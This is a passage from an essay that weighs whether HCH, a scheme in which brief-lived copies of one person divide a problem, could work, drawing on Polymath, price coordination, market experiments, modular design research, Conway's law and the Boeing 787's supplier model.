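The first Polymath project came closer to HCH in the size of its contributions. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a research problem together by posting small ideas as they had them. He hoped for a solution in which no single person had to think very hard. He asked participants to explain an idea briefly and see whether the group could develop it faster, rather than work on it alone for weeks.

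The problem was to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of a given length made from 1, 2 and 3. A "line" is a set of three strings that are the same except in certain positions, where the first string has only 1s, the second only 2s and the third only 3s. For example, 121, 222 and 323 form a line. According to the theorem, if the strings are long enough, any collection containing a fixed share of them, even 1%, must include a line. A proof had existed since 1991, but it used advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

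Work began on 1 February, and 37 days later Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded. In that time 27 people wrote about 800 comments, totaling some 170,000 words. The average comment was therefore a little over 200 words, which an HCH worker could easily write in 15 minutes.

Participants could see every comment and had a shared wiki with summaries and background. At 250 words a minute, the discussion's 170,000 words would take more than 11 hours to read, about 45 times as long as an HCH worker has. Nobody had to read all of it, but regular participants followed much of the discussion as it developed and could remember which approaches had already failed.

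Gowers chose the problem and proposed a first line of attack, but after that participants decided for themselves which ideas to pursue. They could do this because they knew the goal and could see what others were doing. Most of them were trained mathematicians. A handful of people, including Gowers and Terence Tao, did most of the work, although many more contributed. Gowers remarked that the project had turned out to be more like an ordinary collaboration, only somewhat larger, than the mass effort he had imagined.

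Polymath is therefore better evidence for strong HCH, which has shared memory, than for the strict version. But even in strong HCH, nobody could follow one problem for 37 days, as Polymath's most active participants did.

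## How can prices coordinate people who do not see the whole?

De Prony, Blanch and Gorenstein each knew a great deal about their problem before dividing it among other people. A market has nobody in that position. Farmers, truck drivers and shopkeepers who have never met keep a city supplied with food, and none of them plans the whole supply. If HCH could copy whatever makes this possible, the worker at the top might not need to understand the whole problem either.

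### Hayek's example of tin

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no single person has in full. Much of this knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. A central planner can't get it from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek asked how much.

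His answer was that they need to know very little, and he used tin to show why. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone, and its price rises. A company that makes cans doesn't need to know which of these happened, or where. It only needs to know that tin costs more, which is reason enough to use less. Some buyers switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so people who use the substitutes economise as well. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why.

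The can maker is like an HCH worker, who sees only one question and not the reasons behind it. "How should we make these cans?" is hard to answer well without knowing about the tin supply. Adding "if tin costs $30 a kilo" brings the question much closer to a self-contained subtask, because the price replaces a long account of mines and competing uses for tin.

But Hayek's traders differ from HCH workers in two ways. He says the market works because people's limited fields of vision overlap, so information can pass from one person to the next. HCH workers have no contact with their neighbours, so a worker above them would have to collect their answers and announce the price. Hayek's traders also know different things, which is his main reason for leaving decisions to them. HCH workers are copies of one person, so they all start out knowing the same things and differ only in what they have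 learned since.

Hayek also limited his argument to the use of scattered facts, which matters for HCH. He did not claim that prices help people solve scientific problems. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to use scientific knowledge, though he added that someone would still have to choose the experts.

### How a price divides a shared resource

According to Hayek, even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would need something like prices. Without them, it would have to reconsider every use of every resource each time it made a small change.

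Suppose two departments of a company share a machine that can run for 10 hours a day, and the company wants to maximize the total value of their work. With x hours, department A produces work worth 10x − x²/2, and department B produces work worth 6x − x²/2. Each extra hour is worth less than the one before. After x hours, a little more time is worth 10 − x per hour to A and 6 − x per hour to B.

A coordinator announces a price p for each hour, and each manager requests time until a bit more would be worth only p. Manager A therefore requests 10 − p hours and manager B requests 6 − p. The coordinator adds up the requests and changes the price by a fixed rule:

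new price = old price + α × (hours requested − 10), but never below zero.

The number α sets how strongly the price reacts. With α = ¼ and a starting price of zero, the first few rounds are:

| Round | Price | A requests | B requests | Total | Excess over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 7.375 | 3.375 | 10.75 | 0.75 |

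The excess halves in every round. The price stops changing when the requests add up to 10, so (10 − p) + (6 − p) = 10, which gives p = 3. A then gets 7 hours and B gets 3. Their work is worth 45.5 + 13.5 = 59, compared with 55 if each department had 5 hours. No other division of the 10 hours does better, because a bit more time is now worth 3 per hour to both departments, so moving time between them would gain nothing.

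The coordinator never saw either formula, and neither manager knew anything about the other department. In his Stanford lecture slides, *Decomposition Methods*, Boyd extends this rule to many resources. The coordinator raises the price of anything the parts together want too much of and lowers the price of anything left over. Boyd notes that the plans made in intermediate rounds may not be feasible. In the table, the managers request more than 10 hours in every round, so if the coordinator stopped after round 4, someone would have to cut their plans to fit.

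The steps must also be small enough for the price to settle. With α = 1, the price jumps from 0 to 6, requests fall to 4 hours, the price drops back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

Boyd also describes a method in which the coordinator sets quotas instead of prices. Each department might start with 5 hours and report what a bit more time would be worth. A reports 5 per hour and B reports 1, so the coordinator moves some time from B to A and asks again. If the number of hours moved each time is a quarter of the difference between the two reports, the quotas go from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4, then to 6.5 and 3.5, and approach 7 and 3. The quotas always fit within the 10 hours.

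An HCH tree could use either method. Ten rounds with two departments take 20 questions, so a worker with 15 minutes has 45 seconds for each question. The worker could also run one round and pass the new price to a copy, who would run the next. The copy would need only that price to continue, much as de Prony's computers needed only the last row of numbers.

Larger problems need a more elaborate exchange. A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities to get the best total within fixed limits, where every cost and benefit grows in proportion to the quantity. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, showed how to break such a problem into parts. The coordinator sends prices to the manager of each part, who proposes the best plan at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mix of all the proposals so far that stays within the overall limits,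 and this produces new prices. The process finishes after a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe suggested that it gave "a certain rationale" for decentralised decisions within firms.

Their managers can forget everything between rounds, because each set of prices gives them a new problem. The coordinator has to remember old proposals, since the best mix may include some from much earlier rounds. In HCH, a worker would have to write the old proposals into each new question, and with enough of them the question would take more than 15 minutes to read.

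### Prices among people who share a goal

Wentworth and his commenters disagreed about whether methods like prices matter for copies of one person. Wei Dai argued that economists trace most of the inefficiency of real organisations to conflicting interests, which copies would not have. If prices only served to stop selfish people from taking too much, HCH would not need them. Wentworth replied that prices also carry information, and that a group with a single goal could still use them to decide what to produce.

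The machine example supports Wentworth. Both managers want the company to do well, and neither would lie to get more time. They need a price because A's manager doesn't know what an hour is worth to B. Engineers use the same method where nobody has any interests. In a second set of slides, Boyd applies it to traffic on a computer network, where each link can carry only so much data. Every link has a price, and the sender of each data stream sets its rate by the total price of the links along its route. If a stream crosses two links with prices of 1 and 2, its sender faces a price of 3 and doesn't need to know who else is using those links.

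One commenter gave the example of a shared house. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the housemates spent hours every week negotiating what they could do, such as whether they could order takeaway if they put it in the oven for 20 minutes. They later replaced these rules with a charge for risk. Each person did as they liked, estimated the risk in microcovids (one-in-a-million chances of catching the disease), and paid the house $1 for each one. The commenter reported that this greatly reduced the time spent negotiating, even though the housemates trusted one another to be honest about their risks.

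The commenter also described a workplace where colleagues sometimes name a price for a favour, such as staying late for a meeting. Sometimes the person asking was sure the favour was worthwhile, but the price was much higher than they expected, and they then learned of a drawback for their colleague that they had not known about. These are anecdotes from small groups of people who liked the idea of using prices, but they show that honest people with similar aims can lack information that they could learn from a price.

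Another house chose a quota instead. microCOVID's *How our house got our lives back* describes how its seven members each agreed to accept a 1% chance of infection over the next year, and worked out that this allowed each of them 68 microcovids a week. They too reported much less stress. But unless housemates trade, an equal quota can waste some of its benefit, just as giving each department 5 hours produced work worth 55 instead of 59. Someone who badly wants to visit their parents may use up their quota while another housemate has plenty left.

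With the charge, the first house did not have to discuss every takeaway meal, but someone still had to decide how much an infection would cost. At $1 per microcovid, an infection costs the house $1 million. A reader thought this far too high and estimated about $85,000, leaving out lasting illness. A resident defended the higher figure, citing fear of lasting illness and the high value the housemates put on their time. The two estimates differed by a factor of nearly 12, and the housemates could not tell which was right just by setting a price. An HCH worker who set a price for the whole tree would have to make the same kind of judgement, and a mistake would affect every decision below.

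The example gives HCH some support because it shows that people can fit their decisions together without understanding one another's reasons, as HCH requires. But it also suggests that loyal workers would not be enough, since they would still need some way to learn what the others give up because of their choices.

### Evidence from market experiments

Economists have tested in the laboratory how little traders need to know. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported a series of trading games, several with students at Purdue University. In games of this kind, each buyer privately learns what a unit is worth to them, and each seller learns what a unit costs them. Buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone can accept, an arrangement economists call a double auction. The group then plays again with the same values.

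Prices and quantities came very close to the levels where supply equals demand, although nobody knew those levels. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Experimental Economics*, prices clustered even more tightly when the students repeated the exercise, and as few as four buyers and four sellers could be enough. Textbooks at the time said this required perfect information and a great many traders. Smith later recalled that he had not seriously expected the theory to hold up.

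Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss, so buyers could not pay more than the value assigned to them for a unit, and sellers could not accept less than their cost. These markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. The restriction ruled out losing trades, and buyers with higher assigned values could bid more, so they tended to get the units. Gode and Sunder concluded that the result came largely from the rules of the auction, not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

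Critics of this conclusion argue that prices in the simulations did not really converge to the predicted level, and that the restriction isn't part of the auction. The rules of a real market don't stop a buyer from paying more than a unit is worth to them, so a buyer who never does so is already showing a little good sense.

Even so, this may be the most encouraging result for HCH in the research on markets. The programs had no memory and knew nothing about one another, so they were more limited than any HCH worker, yet as a group they did nearly as well as possible. But the experimenters had given every program the exact value of what it was trading. An HCH worker would have to work out that value, which may take most of the effort in a hard problem. For example, a worker with 15 minutes may not be able to give a useful estimate of what another month of research on a new battery is worth.

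Other experiments show where markets do worse. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices consistently moved away from the predicted level when traders had market power, the ability to influence prices to their own advantage. This should be less of a problem for HCH than for human markets, because copies who share a goal have no reason to exploit one another. In laboratory markets where traders can hold an asset and resell it later, prices can also rise far above any reasonable value, because the asset is worth partly what other people will pay for it. Shared goals would not prevent this kind of mistake if the copies took one another's estimates as evidence.

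### When prices are not enough

The machine example was convenient because each extra hour was worth a little less than the last. Suppose instead that every hour is worth 5 to department A, which can use at most 6 hours, and 3 to department B, which can use at most 10. The best plan gives A 6 of the machine's 10 hours and B the other 4. If the price is just below 3, B's manager requests all 10 hours. If it is just above 3, the manager requests none, and the machine stands idle for 4 hours. At exactly 3, B gains nothing from any amount of time, so the manager has no reason to choose 4 hours over any other amount.

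Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, showed that in many cases no set of prices will lead a company's divisions, each deciding independently, to do what is best for the whole company. In Dantzig and Wolfe's method, the coordinator solves this by combining proposals. B's manager has proposed using 10 hours at one price and none at another, so the coordinator takes 40% of the first plan and 60% of the second and tells B to use 4 hours. The prices help the coordinator find the plan, but the department then has to follow an instruction.

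Prices work less well for things that are worth more together than apart. Suppose a company has two machines. Department A needs both for a job worth 10 and can do nothing with one. Department B needs only one, for a job worth 6. The company should give both machines to A. But B's manager will request a machine unless each costs at least 6, which makes the pair cost at least 12, and A's manager will not pay more than 10. Setting a separate price for each machine therefore cannot produce the best result.

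The coordinator can fix this by setting a price for the pair, say 9, and a price of 7 for either machine alone. But n items have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, counting single items, which is 3 for two machines and over a billion for 30. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006) proved in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* that any procedure certain to find the best allocation, whether or not it uses a market, must also reveal prices that would support that allocation. In general, these include a price for every combination, so the amount of communication grows exponentially with the number of items.

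Ideal HCH has unlimited workers, so it could ask about all billion combinations. If each worker has 100 assistants, five levels of delegation provide 10 billion workers at the bottom of the tree. But 100 items have about 10³⁰ combinations, more than any real system could handle. The theorem describes the worst case, in which any combination might have any value, and many practical problems are simpler. Nisan and Segal found that when the items are all alike, people can get very close to the best allocation with far less communication.

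Many firms barely use prices in their internal work. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why, if prices coordinate people so well, everyone doesn't work as an independent contractor and sell each piece of work to whoever needs it next. He observed that an employee who moves between departments usually does so because a manager tells them to, not because wages have changed. He argued that using a market is costly because people have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm avoids many of these costs, and it tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying from outside.

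Copies who share a goal could skip the negotiation, but they would still have to work out what each piece was worth and explain what they needed. A designer who wants a colleague to change a drawing can discuss it with them. To use a price instead, someone would have to define the change precisely and value it, which may take longer than making the change. Coase's question also limits what the success of markets can show about institutions in general. If much of the hard thinking in an economy happens inside firms, where people talk to one another and follow instructions, the prices between those firms don't explain how it gets done.

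### What carries over to HCH

HCH can copy the rule for adjusting prices, because only a short list of numbers has to pass from one round to the next. The other things that keep markets working are harder to copy. Hayek stressed that managers adjust to new circumstances every day, and the results of those adjustments persist. A factory that bought too much tin last month still has it in the warehouse, and its managers remember which supplier delivered late.

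Markets also correct bad estimates by removing the people who make them. A firm that keeps paying more for tin than it can earn from its cans will eventually run out of money and be replaced by one with better judgement. An HCH worker who badly overestimates the value of an approach loses nothing, and the next copy is likely to make the same mistake. Workers could check one another's estimates, but only against other opinions, whereas a firm finds out whether customers buy its cans. A designer could run the tree many times and record which estimates proved right, but the strict version of HCH has no place to keep that record.

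Even a well-run market is better at allocating known goods than at finding new ideas. When tin becomes expensive, companies have a reason to look for a can that uses less of it, but the price doesn't show how to make one. An engineer has to work that out, which may take years. The coordinator in the machine example could divide 10 hours between two departments because each manager already knew what the hours would produce. If the hours were instead divided between two approaches to an unsolved problem in mathematics, nobody could say in advance how much progress another hour would bring. Simon's playground managers in Milwaukee had the same difficulty, since neither could measure the benefit of another dollar.

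Wentworth accepts markets, along with assembly lines, as a real success at dividing problems. He says basically any competitive market with many interchangeable products corresponds to a good way of splitting up some production problem. Prices can coordinate people in these markets largely because the products are interchangeable. A can maker doesn't care which mine the tin came from, so they can learn nearly everything they need to know about the supply from the price. Someone who needs a hinge for a particular door has to know its exact size and where the screws go, which they can't learn from a price.

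## When can a design be divided among separate teams?

An interface is whatever two parts, or two teams, must agree on to fit together, such as the measurements that a hinge and its door must share. In a modular design, the parts interact mainly through a few fixed interfaces, so people can change each part separately. Such a design would suit HCH, because a worker could treat one part almost as a separate problem. But some products are hard to divide this way, and even when a modular design exists, somebody has to find it.

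### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) contains a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the piece he is working on.

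Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time one of them adds a part. Tempus adds all 1,000 parts without a call in about 0.004% of his attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora adds ten parts without a call in about 90% of his (0.99¹⁰). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 + 10 + 1), but he rarely has to repeat one. Simon's rough estimate was that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. On the same assumptions, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000.

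An HCH worker is like a watchmaker whose phone always rings after 15 minutes. Anything the worker hasn't put into an answer by then is lost, so HCH needs problems that can be divided into small, stable pieces. In Simon's parable, Hora already has a watch design made of such pieces. Simon doesn't explain how Hora found this design, but finding it presumably required a good understanding of the whole watch.

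Workers also need to know when a piece is right. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. Ten HCH workers could open the faulty safe by taking one dial each, but they could not split up a sound lock this way, because nobody can tell whether one dial is right until all the others are. Many design problems fall in between, because a part such as a hinge can pass every test on the workbench and still be wrong for the door.

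Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room will settle to a single temperature within hours, but the rooms will take days to reach the same temperature as each other. One can therefore ignore the other rooms when studying what happens in one room over a few hours. Over a few days the rooms do affect each other, but a single temperature is enough to describe each one.

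Like that thermometer, a short answer in HCH has to give the worker above it everything about one branch that matters to the others. This is possible if the branches affect one another only through a few totals, such as weight or cost. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were very rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature, because complex things form much faster out of stable parts. He saw the same pattern in organisations, where people deal mostly with their own department. But HCH workers would be linked only by the formal hierarchy, whereas Simon also remarked that an organisation's formal hierarchy exists only on paper and that its members have many other links with one another.

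### Choosing what to hide

Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the benefit of dividing a program among several programmers depends on the criteria used to divide it. He compared the conventional division, in which each module is one step of what the program does, with his own, in which each module is built around a design decision that nobody outside the module needs to know.

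Suppose a shop wants a program that reads orders, sorts them and prints invoices. If three people write one step each, all three have to know how the program stores an order, and a change to the storage affects everyone's work. If instead one module handles storage and the others call it to get the next order, the author of that module can change the format without telling anyone.

HCH workers would keep such secrets automatically, but in firms this takes discipline. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, a review of research on how firms divide technical work, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) note that colleagues who talk and want to help one another tend to bypass the rules, so modules that are separate in theory often merge into one tangled system. But Parnas's rule is hard to follow without knowing a lot about the program, because whoever divides the work has to foresee which decisions may change and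 which other parts those changes would disrupt.

### Conway's law

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that a design also depends on who talks to whom. Two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so teams that don't communicate will produce parts that aren't connected. He concluded that an organisation will produce designs that copy its own communication structure. In his example, a research firm assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine) and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

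Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. The objection was fair, since the article offers only an argument and a few anecdotes. A computing magazine published it instead, and Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, named the idea Conway's law.

If Conway was right, some designs would be very hard to produce with HCH. He wrote that every organisation has a class of designs it cannot effectively pursue, because the people who would need to communicate have no way to do so. His main example was the military style of organisation, in which each person has one superior and about seven subordinates. Where people communicate only along the lines of command, the systems they design look like the organisation chart. HCH has the same shape, but each worker has up to 100 subordinates in Ought's example.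 If a car's brakes and engine need to exchange signals, only a worker above both designers can arrange for the two designs to fit together.

Conway also wrote that designers are tempted to delegate when a system becomes almost too complex for them to understand, and that they then either struggle until they can make it comprehensible or lose control of it. A designer in a firm may spend months on this struggle, but an HCH worker has to delegate within minutes.

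HCH would also be better than Conway's organisations at replacing its first design. Conway thought that the first design is almost never the best, but that people find it painful and expensive to abandon. A firm already has departments when it takes on a problem, and their managers want to keep them. HCH sets up new branches for each question, so a worker who sees a better way to divide the problem can start again without putting anyone's job at risk.

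### How far a change can spread

Later researchers turned Conway's idea into the mirroring hypothesis, which is that people will have ties to one another where their tasks depend on each other, and few ties elsewhere. Colfer and Baldwin count talking, working in the same place and having the same employer as ties. This pattern can arise because managers put together people whose tasks are connected, or because people who already work together connect their tasks.

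To test the hypothesis, researchers need a measure of how strongly the parts of a product depend on each other. Suppose a program has four files in a chain, where A uses B, B uses C and C uses D. A dependency matrix has a row and a column for each file, with a 1 wherever the file in the row depends on the file in the column. The chain has three direct dependencies. But a change to D may require changes to C, then B, then A, so the full matrix also includes indirect dependencies. It counts each file as depending on itself, too.

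| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The propagation cost is the share of cells that contain a 1, here 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. This is also the average share of the program that a change to one file could affect. A change to D could affect all four files, C three, B two, and A only itself, for an average of 2.5 files out of four. For a large program, a computer can find the indirect dependencies by repeatedly multiplying the matrix of direct ones by itself. The square shows which files are connected in two steps, the cube in three, and so on.

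Propagation cost depends on the pattern of dependencies as well as their number. If A, B and C each used just D, there would still be three direct dependencies, but only seven cells would contain a 1, and the propagation cost would be about 44%.

If a design had a high propagation cost, HCH would have to repeat questions. When a worker revised one part, other workers would have to reconsider every part the change could affect, and someone would have to explain the change to each of them.

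### Do products match the organisations that make them?

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared software products that do the same job but come from very different organisations. Some came from small teams who mostly worked for one firm in one place. The others were open-source projects, in which volunteers around the world write code that anyone may read and change. One version of the Linux operating system credited 515 contributors in 54 countries. The researchers matched products of similar size where they could, and used a program to find which files called functions in other files.

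| Product type | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (another version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
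| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In all five product types, the open-source product had the lower propagation cost, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. GnuCash and MyBooks have almost the same number of files (466 and 471), but a change to one file could affect about 36 files in GnuCash and about 222 in MyBooks. If the type of organisation made no difference, the chance that the open-source product would have the lower propagation cost in all five types would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

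Gnumeric, the least modular of the open-source products, had a less scattered group of developers than the others. One person made almost 40% of the recorded changes, and four people made about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%, the four most active people made less than a quarter of the changes. This fits the hypothesis, although MacCormack and colleagues point out that Gnumeric's lack of modularity may itself have discouraged contributors.

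One explanation for these results is that people who rarely meet make fewer connections between the parts they build, whereas colleagues in one office take shortcuts. If so, HCH workers, who never meet, might produce modular designs without trying. But volunteers may also join a project only if it is modular enough for them to understand a piece of it. Open-source projects would then succeed only where a founder had already found a good way to divide the work. The first version of Linux, which Linus Torvalds released in 1991, had only 45 components, few enough for one person to know them all. MacCormack and colleagues think his early choices were critical to its success, and that both explanations probably apply.

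The study covers only software, which has no physical constraints such as heat or weight. It also didn't compare how well the products performed, so it doesn't show that the modular ones worked better.

Several studies of single projects connect communication with results. MacCormack and colleagues summarise three. Sosa and colleagues (2004) found that the teams designing a jet engine mostly talked to each other where their parts met, but that mismatches were more likely when a connection crossed the boundary between two groups or two systems of the engine. Cataldo and colleagues (2006) found that programmers finished tasks faster when their communication followed the dependencies in the code, and Gokpinar and colleagues (2006) found that teams in a car project who did the same produced better subsystems. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* also lists as supportive a study of Windows Vista that Nagappan,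 Murphy and Basili carried out with Microsoft.

The jet engine findings are the most worrying for HCH. Even engineers who could phone one another were more likely to miss a connection when it crossed a boundary, and HCH puts a boundary around every worker.

Mirroring is common but not universal. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, most of them published between 2000 and 2015. Of the 50 that looked for mirroring in firms and industries, 70% found it, 22% found it in part and 8% did not. Of the 18 that looked for it in open collaborative projects, most of which made software, 56% did not find it. This is compatible with the results on Linux and GnuCash, because a project can be more modular than a commercial product and still have people working across the boundaries between its modules, as the core developers of several open projects did.

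### When the division is wrong

Separate teams can improve their own parts for years and still miss a better way to put the parts together. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark showed this in 1990 with firms that made photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto computer chips. MacCormack and colleagues recount that a different firm took the lead with each new generation of equipment. The new machines linked the components in a new way, but the established firms had organised their departments and their habits of sharing information around the old links. According to Colfer and Baldwin, these firms had trouble even seeing the advantages of the new designs.

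Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap and give other examples. The many specialised firms in the American construction industry are each suited to the current way of building, and they have been unable to adopt innovations that require several of them to change at once. The Japanese bicycle-parts firm Shimano introduced an integrated drive train that was better than separately made parts. Demand for the separate parts vanished, and the firms that specialised in them left the business.

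HCH has no permanent departments, so it would not carry an old division of work from one product to the next. But the same problem could arise within a single question. If the top worker asks separately for a better chain, better gears and better brakes, nobody below has been asked whether to design them together. A worker on gears might suggest doing so, but would have to see the advantage without knowing what the others were doing.

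The opposite mistake is to separate parts that still depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford tried to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to its suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai seemed to be succeeding by moving more slowly. Colfer and Baldwin count ten studies in which firms did badly because they divided a product too early. Boeing had similar trouble with its 787 airliner.

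Firms that knew more than their own tasks required did much better. In 20 studies, firms divided the tasks but kept broader knowledge of the product, and all of them performed well. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers like to study successful firms, so others may have tried this and failed. Broader knowledge should still help, because a firm that understands how an engine part it buys works can notice when the part will cause trouble elsewhere. Workers in strict HCH would have this knowledge only if the copied person already had it.

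### Who writes the interfaces?

IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, is the standard example of a successful modular design. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, in a 2000 book, described it as the first modular computer system. Once its interfaces were fixed, specialised firms could make individual parts that worked with the rest. A company could design a disk drive, for example, without knowing how the processor worked. The computer industry gradually split into makers of separate modules.

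The people who set the interfaces needed to know much more. Colfer and Baldwin describe a "lengthy and arduous" process in which designers first have to find out which parts depend on which, and why. They can then remove some of the dependencies by setting rules about what each part does, how the parts connect and how to test them. They can hide the inside of one part from the designers of another only after setting these rules.

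The disk drive shows why the order matters. The designers of its interface have to settle how fast data will move, which commands the drive must accept, and what happens if the processor makes a request while the drive is busy. To choose a speed, they need to know what processors will require and what drives can manage at a reasonable cost. If they leave out an important case, two teams can both follow the rules and still build parts that do not work together. OS/360, the software for the same computers, was much harder to divide successfully.

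Close-knit teams have often done this preparatory work, which lets others work separately. Several departments at Black & Decker collaborated intensely to design a range of power tools around standard components. Netscape wrote the code of the Mozilla web browser, and when open-source developers rejected it as too complex, a team at the company made it more modular while keeping the same functions.

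The people who divided the work knew far more than those who worked on the parts, as with de Prony's tables. The disk-drive makers show that people can do useful work behind an interface, but not that people with an equally narrow view of the system could have designed that interface.

### What could an HCH tree design?

HCH could probably design products whose interfaces are already well known. If the copied person is an experienced bicycle designer, the top worker can specify the usual sizes and ask for a frame, wheels and brakes separately. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components at three air-conditioning firms, supports this in part. Among components with stable designs, the firms shared less information with suppliers of the loosely connected ones. But they presumably still shared some, and their suppliers remembered earlier orders.

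For a new product, someone in the tree would have to work out the interfaces. A product with 100 parts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs that might affect each other. A single worker with 15 minutes would have less than a fifth of a second for each pair. But the worker could assign each part to an assistant, who could ask 99 further copies, one for each other part, whether changing that other part would affect the assigned one. The answers to these 9,900 questions would fill in a dependency matrix, which other workers could search for groups of parts that belong together.

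HCH has the advantage of enough workers to ask about every pair of parts in a product, a check few firms could afford. It would find dependencies that a competent person can recognise when asked about two parts by name. It would be less reliable for parts that do not exist yet, since whether a motor will overheat the battery beside it depends on which motor and battery the other workers choose. Asking about pairs can also miss a problem that arises only when three parts are combined. Firms often discover such problems by building the product and watching it fail.

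Workers in strict HCH can still coordinate through the worker above them. That worker might ask for a motor, read the answer, and include the motor's heat and weight in the question about the battery. If no suitable battery exists, the worker can go back and ask for a different motor. This should work well when a few numbers describe everything that matters, as they did in Simon's building. When the battery's designer needs to understand the motor in detail, the worker above has to understand both well enough to know what to pass on.

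Strong HCH removes part of this difficulty. The worker on the battery can receive a reference to the worker on the motor, ask questions directly and read the records of earlier decisions. The two workers can then negotiate an interface that nobody above them foresaw, which is what Conway thought a design organisation needed. Open-source projects give some reason to think this can work. Five of the studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review describe temporary groups that worked on closely connected tasks in short bursts, and Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools made this possible.

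But the contributors to those projects could come back the next day, and some core developers worked on many modules. Large engineering projects likewise rely on a systems integrator, a firm that understands the parts it buys from others well enough to manage how they fit together. In strong HCH, the records could hold all the facts such a firm knows, but each new worker would have 15 minutes to find the ones that mattered. If the copied person were an experienced aircraft engineer, they would already know where problems usually arise between a wing and an engine. But in a new kind of aircraft, problems may arise somewhere else, and workers would have to recognise them from notes written by people who did not know they were there.

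## What went wrong when Boeing divided the 787 among suppliers?

The Boeing 787 Dreamliner is a long-haul airliner with a fuselage and wings made largely of carbon-fibre composite. Boeing launched it in April 2004 and left much more of the design to other companies than it had on earlier aircraft. It delivered the first 787 more than three years late. Each partner designed one section to a written specification, a little like a worker near the top of an HCH tree. Unlike such a worker, each partner was a large firm that had years to do the work and could phone Boeing when something was unclear.

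### What Boeing changed

On earlier aircraft, Boeing did most of the detailed design itself and sent suppliers the drawings. For the 787, it told its main partners what each section had to do and where it had to connect to the others, and the partners did the detailed design and managed their own suppliers. Mitsubishi in Japan took on the main part of the wings, Alenia in Italy took on part of the middle fuselage, and Vought in the United States took on the rear. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Boeing 787* also lists wing tips from Korea and landing gear from Britain.

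Several companies shared the assembly work. Alenia and Vought set up a joint venture, Global Aeronautica, to join four fuselage sections in South Carolina. Converted 747s would then fly the joined sections to Everett, near Seattle, where Boeing would do the final assembly. SupplyChainBrain (2007) reported that all the partners had to use the same design software and a shared website. CIO Insight's *Boeing: New Jet, New Way of Doing Business* reported that this online modelling let Boeing trust its partners with entire sections, "from concept to production".

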